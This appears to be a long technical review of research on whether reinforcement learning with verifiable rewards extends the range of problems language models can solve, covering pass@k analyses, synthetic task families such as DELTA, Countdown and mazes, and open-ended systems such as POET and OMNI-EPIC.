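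However, the type of feedback changed along with the choice of problems. Training used only penalties on problems with no successes and only rewards on problems with eight. Yao and colleagues also saw a gain on AIME 2025 when their model learned only from below-average answers. Penalties may therefore preserve rare solutions better than rewards do, whichever problems they come from.

Some of the selected problems were also within reach. If a model has a 90 percent chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight training attempts 93 percent of the time. Sampling more answers per problem would better distinguish such problems from those that are out of reach.

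### How many of the gains are real

Chen and colleagues also tracked 265 test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of ordinary RLVR, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By epoch 20 it solved only 38, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The overall score showed only the net loss of 114 problems, not the 38 gains.

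Some of those gains are luck. If the success rate on a problem has not changed, each success is equally likely to come from the base model's attempts or the later model's. The chance that all c successes come from the later model is about 1/2^c, which is 50 percent for one success and 3 percent for five. Of the 38 gains at epoch 20, 17 had at least two successes and only 3 had at least five. Of the 152 losses, 32 were problems that the base model had solved at least five times.

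Even the 70 early gains could be due to chance, because an unchanged model that solved each of the 265 problems in 0.12 percent of its attempts would also solve about 70 of them in a fresh batch of 256 attempts. There were probably some real gains despite the net loss, but the experiment supports a handful much better than dozens.

Chen and colleagues used their analysis to design a remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating. After the model generates a group of eight answers to a problem, the method estimates how much pass@k could still rise with further training on that problem. It gives the most weight to problems with no correct answers and skips those with four or more. The table compares its results with those of the base model and REINFORCE.

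| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, gating | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the first three tests, the modified training barely changes pass@256 while improving accuracy by 9 to 13 points. Better accuracy therefore doesn't require narrowing the range of problems the model can solve. The only evidence that the method extends that range comes from AIME 2025, where 10 points correspond to three problems. Chen and colleagues ran each method once, on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

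### Problems chosen because base models fail them

On many of the tests in these studies, the base model already solves nearly every problem given enough attempts, so training can reduce the number solved but can hardly increase it. ProRL's base model, for example, solved 99.6 percent of MATH500 and all 40 problems of AMC 2023 within 8,192 attempts.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore built a test from problems that base models fail. They presented it at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. They started with 53,682 problems from two public collections of competition mathematics and filtered them in stages:

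1. They removed multiple-choice questions, questions that depended on pictures and questions whose answers were not whole numbers, which left 34,515.
2. They kept only problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model failed in 16 attempts, and took a random sample of those.
3. They kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two much stronger models, reached the recorded answer within two attempts. This removed many problems whose recorded answers were wrong.
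4. They removed problems that appear in standard tests, which left 184.
5. They gave 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem.

There are 181 problems that at least one of the 21 models failed, and 41 that all 11 base models failed. For any base model on the list, an evaluator can test its trained version on only the problems the base model failed. The base model's score on those problems is zero, so the trained version's gains can't be canceled out by losses on problems the base model had solved.

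Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that three families of models trained by reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1 and the Nemotron model from ProRL) made little progress at 1,024 attempts. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, from a newer family, did better. The researchers suspect that the Qwen3 models' training data resembled the test more closely, so their success is not evidence for a particular training method.

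The result counts against ProRL's claim, at least in mathematics. But ProRL predicted the smallest gains in that field, and MATH-Beyond contains none of the puzzles on which ProRL's model kept its lead.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues designed the test so that every problem the trained model solved would count as an expansion. But whenever problems are chosen because the base model failed them, an evaluator should also give the base model a fresh batch of attempts and credit the trained model only with the difference between their results.

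Faulty marking can also create false gains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways common verifiers reject correct answers. Some read only the first boxed answer, some require the word "Answer" before the result, and some reject three correct numbers if they are listed in a different order. Training against such a verifier teaches a model to use the expected format, so a problem the base model had already solved can look newly solved. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if any boxed expression in it matches the correct one, and this rule raised the base model's score on all of their tests. They attribute part of the gain from short RLVR runs to better presentation.

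### Agents that search for information

The studies so far gave models a question and marked one written answer. Zhai and colleagues asked in April 2026 whether the result differs for agents, whose options grow with each step they can take. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt is limited to T rounds of interaction with the environment. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

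One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, whose questions each draw on more than one encyclopedia article. The model could search ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. A second copy was trained with SFT on model search sequences for the same 200 questions. Each version then made 64 attempts at 100 problems of each of three types: mathematics without any tool, comparisons of two things named in the question, and "bridge" questions, where the first search should reveal what to search for next.

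| Problem type | Solved by base | Solved after GRPO | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison, up to 5 searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge, up to 5 searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The main result is that on bridge questions, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model with a single attempt (33.5 against 36.3 percent), but overtook it at around four attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64. This is the reverse of the pattern in Yue and colleagues' study, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent can do.

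Six changed problems are very little evidence for that. If training had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, would be 2 × (6 + 1) / 64, or about 0.22. Adding the comparison questions gives ten gains and two losses, and the same test then gives 0.04. But Zhai and colleagues present the bridge questions as the special case and did not predict the combined result.

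No experiment can confirm expansion if it is defined as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with unlimited attempts. After 64 failures, for example, the base model's true success rate on a problem could still be as high as 4.6 percent, and at that rate it would almost always solve the problem within 256 attempts.

The number of searches raises a further doubt. This table shows how many of the 100 bridge questions each version solved within 64 attempts:

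| Searches allowed | Base model | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The base model solved 67 bridge questions with one search, though a true bridge question should be almost impossible to solve that way. It may have known the missing fact, guessed it, or found the second paragraph directly from the wording of the question. The trained agent led by 4 problems both with one search and with five. If training had mainly taught it to chain searches, the lead should have grown once a second search was possible.

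Zhai and colleagues inspected the five questions gained through training. In each case, the base model found the linking person or thing but failed to use it properly in the next search, while the trained agent copied it directly into its reasoning. This fits their claim about chaining, although they chose the five cases because the trained agent had succeeded. They describe the change as a shift of probability towards strategies the base model already had. Yue and colleagues give a similar description for mathematics but draw the opposite conclusion about whether training adds new abilities.

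SFT did worse here than in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It gained three bridge questions and lost seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence for a difference between the two trained versions is stronger. GRPO solved nine bridge questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that GRPO missed (p ≈ 0.02 under the same test).

The difference in training examples probably explains why SFT helped in one study and not in the other. The mathematics model imitated solutions to a very large and varied set of problems. The search agent imitated 200 sequences built from a fixed template, and the average number of different search sequences it produced in 64 attempts at a question fell from 40 to 15, compared with 45 after GRPO. Imitation can evidently widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on what it imitates, so neither study supports a general ranking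 of SFT and reinforcement learning.

### Larger models

Wu and colleagues' counts include models of several sizes, each compared with its own starting point:

| Trained model | Parameters | Kept | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | −4.9% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | −1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | −2.1% |
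| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | −0.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | −0.3% |

The net loss is smaller in the larger models. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 16 gains and 23 losses are compatible with no change. Size may not be the cause, since the models also differ in their training, and the 14-billion-parameter models were given half as many attempts and were not run on one of the programming tests. Yue and colleagues found a large gap on Minerva even in a 32-billion-parameter model, but that model's base version had no earlier training in long reasoning. The models in this table had all learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning began.

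## Experiments on tasks with adjustable difficulty

When a model solves a new competition problem after RLVR, its pretraining data may have included a similar one, and researchers who work with public models usually can't check. They can remove much of this doubt with a *synthetic task family*, a set of problems that a program generates on demand, such as mazes or chains of operations on a string of letters. Researchers can invent a task that no model has been trained on, or pretrain a small model from scratch so that they know everything in its training data. They can also train the model on the generator's low difficulty settings and test it on higher ones.

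### From no success to complete success

The most dramatic result comes from DELTA, a collection of computer-generated programming problems that Sun, Cao and colleagues introduced in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. The factory can remove the colour at the front of the strip, add a colour at the end, and route the robot according to the colour it removed. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. Solutions to the original game existed only as images, so no model could have learned the language in pretraining.

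In one puzzle family, called HAS, the model has to write a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems. The 95 percent upper bound on its average success rate is therefore about 0.023 percent.

The model learned nothing from ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward, because every attempt in every group failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 percent of attempts producing a fully correct program. One weakness of partial credit is that a program that rejects every robot still passes all the test cases in which rejection is correct.

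The partial credit had still moved the model close enough to a solution for pass/fail rewards to work. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100 percent. The trained model solved the whole test set. The researchers call the jump *grokking*, a term for sudden generalisation after a long plateau.

The batch size helps explain the plateau. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, the model would write a correct program only about once every 13 steps. Each success makes the next more likely, so learning is slow while successes are rare and speeds up once they are common. A steep curve alone therefore does not show that the model had a sudden insight.

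With a budget of 128 attempts, this is clear frontier movement, although the base model may have had a tiny chance of success. But the 100 test problems are very similar, and one general method for finding a sequence on a tape solves them all, so the jump from 0 to 100 percent may be the result of a single discovery.

Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were closely related to HAS. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model mastered HAS after training on the family that involved checking whether a tape matched a repeating pattern. It made little progress on HAS after training on the other family, which involved reading the colours as binary digits and checking whether the number was large enough. On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit slightly raised the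 share of passed test cases, but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

### Harder, recombined and unfamiliar problems

A model that masters one family of problems may not be able to use its new skill on others. To test this, Sun and colleagues had the same model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained it on 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. The base model already solved some of these, so the researchers used pass/fail rewards from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70 percent near step 200.

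Some of the same researchers had run similar tests three months earlier in OMEGA, where Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 mathematics problems per experiment. The table compares the two studies.

| Test problems | DELTA, bouncing balls | OMEGA, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of the training problems | 50–75% on easy, 15–50% on medium, below 10% on hard | Up 53 points on logic puzzles, 8 on geometry and 4 on greatest common divisors |
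| Two trained skills combined | From near 0 to 60–70% | Mostly up by 6 points or less |
| A different approach needed | Near 0% | Often 0%; down from 70 to 40% on matrix rank |

Both models improved on problems somewhat harder than those in training, but the gain shrank as the problems got harder. On OMEGA's greatest common divisor problems, the model solved 3 percent at level 5 both before and after training on levels 1 to 4.

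The studies disagree about whether models can combine skills they learned separately. In OMEGA, the model often learned both skills well but still failed on problems that needed them together. For instance, training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve its results on problems that required both. In DELTA, a model trained separately on problems with moving containers and problems with gravity could usually solve problems that combined them.

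Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge two pieces of a simulation, while a combined mathematics problem needs a new line of reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and amounts of training data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

Neither model learned to change its approach. On OMEGA's matrix problems, training improved the model by 56 points on problems that suited the familiar method but made it 30 points worse on those that didn't. In one other OMEGA experiment, accuracy on the unfamiliar problems rose by 10 points, but the model's written reasoning showed that it was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simpler ones.

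DELTA's unfamiliar cases included balls that bounce along a perfectly repeating path. A fully general simulator should handle these like any other path, so the failures may mean that the model's programs were accurate only in situations like those in training.

### Learning to combine known skills

Researchers can study how models combine skills more directly if they teach a model each skill before reinforcement learning begins. Yuan, Chen and colleagues did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026. Their skills are functions that change a string of letters. In an invented example, f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, so g(f(abc)) is cbaa. After the model had learned the individual functions, reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct results on combinations of them.

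After this training, the model could solve combinations of functions it had never seen, including chains longer than any in training. The ability also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's component skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model very good at them but did not teach it to combine them, which required practice on at least simple combinations.

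They also argue that the pass@k result reported by Yue and colleagues, in which base models catch up after many attempts, holds only for tasks that the base model already does fairly well.

As with the adding system described earlier, a better success rate on longer chains may only mean that the model makes fewer mistakes on each function, not that it has learned to combine them. Kong, Liu and colleagues, in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), ran an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. They used the same string functions and added rules about which earlier results each function receives. A model first imitated worked solutions to chains of three functions. Reinforcement learning then continued with either single functions or chains of three, for 300 steps in both cases. On new chains of four functions, accuracy was:

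| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on chains of three | 42.6% |

Kong and colleagues report that training on chains made the model as accurate on single functions as practicing them directly did. Most of the gap between 14.8 and 42.6 percent therefore seems to come from learning to combine functions. On chains of up to eight functions, the model with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the one trained only by imitation, by about 40 points on average, though accuracy declined as the chains got longer.

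The researchers also removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement-learning problems. Adding them back as single-function exercises helped little on longer chains, but adding them back inside chains largely restored performance. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills too, while practice on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks. This could explain part of OMEGA's weak result, since its models practised each skill only in isolation.

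*Select and Improve* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on problems that link several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Each calculation uses the result of the one before. When the model had first imitated examples with two linked calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it had imitated only single calculations, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills.

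*Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Chain length may explain some of the difference. Yuan and colleagues found that practice on simple combinations was enough. A model that can't yet combine skills is more likely to get a chain of two right by luck than a chain of three or more, and in *Select and Improve* the model had to complete at least three calculations before it could earn a reward.

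### Longer solutions and new structures

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a task in which the model must combine several given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, it can reach 24 by calculating 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A chain of functions gets harder only by getting longer, but Countdown solutions of the same length can have different structures.

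The researchers turn each solution into a tree that shows which operations feed into which. The example has the pattern A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). They then test separately whether a model can solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, and whether it can use a pattern they removed from training in puzzles with as many numbers as before. In the terms used earlier, the first is a harder problem and the second is closer to a new strategy.

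The models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved these shares:

| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

To test whether the model could learn new patterns, Park and colleagues removed A ÷ B + C and every four-number pattern built on it. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing patterns, starting with the three-number version. The base model could already write expressions of this form but rarely did so on puzzles where they were the answer, so training taught it when to use them.

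Puzzles with the same count of numbers varied in difficulty depending on the structure of the solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was most reliable when a four-number solution split into two equal halves, as in (A + B) ÷ (C + D). When the final operation was a division, 88 percent of its answers with this balanced structure were correct, compared with 77 percent when the complicated part came first and 61 percent when it came last, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). Park and colleagues attribute the difference to planning, because the model writes from left to right and has to commit to the division before it has worked out what to divide by. In a controlled comparison, a model trained by imitation learned the patterns in a different order, so the puzzles alone don't determine the order.

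Any difficulty scale based on length can hide differences in structure between problems of the same length. The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles starts from a random expression, and there are 120 ways to write A + B + C + D but only one way to write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). A test built this way mostly measures performance on simple addition patterns, so a model could score well on four-number puzzles without learning the hard structures. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing a pattern first and then finding numbers to fit it.

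### Controlling what the model has already seen

Developers had pretrained all the models discussed so far on vast collections of text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own models instead. Each had only 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, such as counting the animals in several zoos. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve.

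The researchers then applied GRPO with problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. They counted a solution as correct only if the final answer and every intermediate step were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent. Training on these problems also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

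Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Like Mingjie Liu and colleagues in *ProRL*, they attribute the conflicting results to differences in how well pretraining covers the test problems. Their evidence from problems with 2 to 10 operations is weaker than it looks, because the model's pass@128 on those problems was already close to 100 percent after pretraining and no training method could have raised it much. The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is better evidence, because the base model had almost no successes there for training to amplify.

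Another experiment varied the setting of the word problems. In pretraining, the model saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as zoos, but only two-operation problems in another, such as schools. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the longer reasoning over to the second setting when problems in that setting made up none or 0.1 percent of pretraining, but succeeded when they made up 1 percent, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60 percent. A very small amount of earlier exposure can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning appears to create an ability, and nobody could rule out exposure of 1 percent in a public model.

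*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also controls pretraining, using a model that learned simple rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning with only a pass/fail reward for the final answer let the model solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with a much larger budget. A simpler method, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off.

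### Component skills without a complete solution

If a model has every component skill, it might seem that reinforcement learning only has to put them together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tests this idea and proposes two measurements to make before training:

- *Full-solution support* is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts.
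- *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model performs each *primitive skill*, meaning each component operation tested on its own. The score is that of the weakest skill, since one unreliable step can ruin a solution.

Together, the two measurements define three regimes. When both are high, the task is in the *amplification* regime, where reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent. When the model has the skills but rarely produces a full solution, the task is *composition-limited*. When both are low, the task is *acquisition-limited*, and the model probably needs to learn some of the skills by other means first. If a model solves a task but seems to lack the skills for it, Qu treats this as a sign that the measurements are wrong, perhaps because the model uses a different method.

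The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 47215 gives 72154, and applying G to that result gives 02154. Each test problem combines two to four operations and includes both F and G. Qu prepared three small models with different amounts of supervised training, then gave them all the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@64 before and after GRPO, in percent.

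| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

After supervised training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. Two of them still learned nothing from GRPO because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A hundred examples of combinations were enough for these two to start learning from GRPO.

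Gemma seems to be an exception because it improved from zero, but it already had a tiny chance of success before GRPO, which the test was too small to detect reliably. In records from before GRPO, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Six successes in 128,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.005 percent. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would contain no success about 64 percent of the time.

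The evidence for full-solution support is much stronger than the evidence for primitive coverage. The models trained on F and then on 300 combinations scored close to zero on G alone, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved under GRPO, so testing G in isolation missed a skill they had. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that measuring primitive coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known.

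### Mazes and a new limit

In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in a model that takes images as well as text. The model is given a picture of a maze and must write the moves from start to finish. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, solved fewer than 1 percent of mazes in one attempt when the path was longer than two steps.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five steps. The reward included partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake, so the model could learn from attempts that never reached the exit. They then tested it on paths of up to ten steps. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved by the base and trained models, along with a calculated result for a simple program that is given the path length and picks random moves without reversing direction.

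| Path length | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts | Guessing, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.1 | 61.1 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 0.2 | 29.9 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 steps | 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| 6 steps | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 41 | 65 |
| 7 steps | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14 | 30 |
| 8 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Shen and colleagues describe this as moving the boundary from two steps to about six. They regard the base model's scores of zero, even with 1,024 attempts, as decisive evidence that training created new behaviour rather than making existing solutions more frequent. The trained model hits its own limit at eight steps.

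The guessing program makes those zeros harder to interpret. Only 324 five-step paths never reverse direction, so random guesses among them would solve nearly all five-step mazes within 1,024 attempts. The base model did far worse, which suggests that its answers had a more basic problem than poor planning. At six and seven steps, the trained model also solved fewer mazes than the guessing program would.

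Success rates on single attempts are a fairer measure. The trained model succeeded 7.6 percent of the time on five-step mazes, compared with 0.3 percent for guessing, and 0.5 percent of the time on six-step mazes, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The model learned something about reading mazes, and a little of this extended beyond the training range, but its difficulty ceiling is one step at the 70 percent standard for a single attempt.

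The skill partly transferred to real maps. On MapBench, a route-finding test in which 1.0 is perfect and higher scores are worse, the trained model improved from 2.29 to 1.47 on trail maps but only from 1.93 to 1.91 on city streets. A copy trained by imitation on the same mazes scored 1.90 on trail maps and 1.94 on city streets.

### Accuracy at each difficulty level

*Frontier Learning*, whose results on dice puzzles appeared earlier, tracks accuracy by difficulty level while it adjusts the problem generator during training. Faro and colleagues choose problems by a quantity they call regret. If the model gets s of its n attempts at a problem right, then

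regret = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0

One success in eight attempts gives a regret of 0.875, and seven successes give 0.125. Problems that the model always or never solves have a regret of zero. The method favours settings with high average regret and often creates new ones by changing one of these slightly, for example by adding a die.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 500 steps on a puzzle about finding the largest connected area in a grid. Every training method reached nearly perfect scores on the easy levels. On the medium levels, Frontier Learning reached 84.0 percent and the best alternative 54.0 percent. On the hard levels, the figures were 47.2 and 18.2 percent, and Frontier Learning was still improving when training ended. In decimal arithmetic, however, all of Frontier Learning's advantage came from the easy and medium levels, and the methods were about equal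 on the hard ones.

Faro and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On the dice puzzles, the full method reached an average accuracy of 71.8 percent. Without the small changes to existing settings, it reached 33.5 percent, about the same as training on a fixed set of levels. The gain therefore depended mainly on a steady supply of problems slightly different from those the model was already learning to solve.

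The design can show that a difficulty ceiling rises, but it doesn't test whether a model can go beyond the difficulty of its training. The researchers excluded the test settings from training, but the generator could still produce training problems that were just as hard. They also gave each model only one attempt per problem, so the results don't show how many of the hard problems the base model could have solved with more attempts.

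### Applying the results to larger systems

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it previously had almost no chance of solving. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens when a company trains a large general-purpose system.

The models in these studies have between 100 million and about 8 billion parameters, and models this small lack many skills that training can add. A larger model may already have learned in pretraining what DELTA's model needed hundreds of steps to discover. On the same puzzles, RLVR would then seem only to make the larger model better at problems already within its reach. Testing whether it can learn to solve problems beyond its reach would require much harder puzzles, which these studies didn't include. In Countdown, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made little difference on six-number puzzles,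 but that is a narrow range to extrapolate from.

Training on one narrow family of problems also concentrates the learning signal. DELTA's model worked on about 21,600 HAS problems, counting repeats, during the 450 steps when its performance stayed near zero. If HAS made up 1 percent of a mixed training set and the model needed the same amount of practice, the plateau would last 45,000 steps. Sun and colleagues warn that hard problems get diluted like this and recommend that evaluators track them separately. A broad training set could also help by including related skills that shorten the search, but the failed curriculum in DELTA shows that loosely related problems may not be enough.

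Tasks with adjustable difficulty can also offer partial rewards, which real tasks often lack. A maze generator has the correct path and can give credit for each move along it, and a programming problem comes with test cases. Nobody can score a partial attempt at an unsolved mathematical problem as reliably. Training succeeded with pass/fail rewards alone in the bouncing-ball experiment and Qu's study, but only where the model already succeeded occasionally. Sun and colleagues expect that detailed marking schemes and programs that check each step of a proof could provide similar rewards in mathematics and science.

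Two of the studies looked for the same effects in more realistic settings. Kong and colleagues compared the written reasoning of two versions of Qwen3-4B on 643 mathematics problems and found that the version with more reinforcement learning combined short sequences of steps in more varied ways. Park and colleagues found that a model trained to write formal proofs, like their Countdown models, tended toward solutions that split into balanced parts. Both findings concern the form of the solutions and don't show that the models could solve harder problems as a result.

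## Systems that set their own problems or learn from their own experience

In *Frontier Learning*, a program adjusted the training problems to the model, but Faro and colleagues still tested the model on fixed difficulty levels. Some systems have no fixed levels because they invent their own problems as they learn, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. A system that solves 70 percent of its own problems in every round may be solving much harder ones by the end, or it may be setting itself the same exercise repeatedly. The total number of solved problems rises in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

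### Counting environments created and solved

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), published in 2019, breeds obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them. Each agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. POET starts with a trivial course and a random agent, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses whose agents are doing well, discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current agents, and keeps the most novel of the rest.
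2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tests agents on each other's courses, and replaces an agent with a copy of a better one.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed a way to tell whether such a system is still making progress. They track the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved* (ANNECS). A new environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

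- It is neither too easy nor too hard when measured against every agent the run has produced so far, including retired ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

The count therefore excludes courses that an earlier agent could already cross and courses that no agent ever crosses. If the system runs out of new challenges, it can keep generating courses, but the count stops rising. The slope of the curve is the rate at which the system finds and solves challenges that no earlier agent had mastered. Unlike the Ceiling Drift Rate, ANNECS needs no difficulty scale, but it can't measure how much harder the later challenges are, because slightly rougher terrain and an entirely new kind of obstacle each add one to the count.

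The original POET's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations. A few hand-picked settings, such as stump height and gap width, described all its courses, and it gradually ran out of new combinations. Enhanced POET draws its terrain with a neural network that evolves during the run. Its count rose almost linearly for 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to learn. Slower growth can therefore mean that few challenges remain or that each one needs more training. Recording the training time for every course would help distinguish these two causes.

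Wang and colleagues also tested whether the later courses were harder. They took 15 courses that POET had solved at early, middle and late stages of five runs, and trained new agents on them with as much computation as POET had used. Some agents trained directly on the course, and others trained on a series of versions that changed gradually from flat ground to the full terrain. Both approaches worked on early courses but did much worse than POET on middle and late ones. POET's perfect record was guaranteed because the researchers chose only courses it had solved, but that doesn't explain why the new agents did worse on the later courses.

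*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) uses ANNECS to test whether the agents, rather than the courses, limit progress. The ANNECS count grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations for agents with a fixed network of two 40-unit layers, but kept rising at a steady rate for agents whose networks could add units and connections. Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed-size agents eventually lack the capacity for harder courses.

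The slowdown is clearer than its cause. The growing agents also used a different training algorithm and more trial runs. The best version generally ended up with fewer units than the other methods' networks, which a simple shortage of capacity does not easily explain. Nasir and colleagues ran each method only twice because each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 hours of processor time.

### Endless variations on one task

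Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, object that ANNECS can rise forever without the system becoming more generally able. Their example is a system that invents only mazes. Every new maze adds to the count if the agent struggles with it before solving it.

The objection covers two cases. If the mazes keep getting harder, the system is learning to solve harder problems, though only in one narrow field. If each agent only memorises the turns of its own maze, it will fail the next one until it memorises that too. A thousand equally easy mazes would then add a thousand to the count without raising the difficulty ceiling.

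*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial answer. In this system, a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and writes the code for each simulated world. To count under the paper's measure, ANNECS-OMNI, a task must meet the two conditions of ANNECS, and a language model that sees the archive of solved tasks must also judge it interesting. In principle, this would exclude a new maze that differs little from the many already solved.

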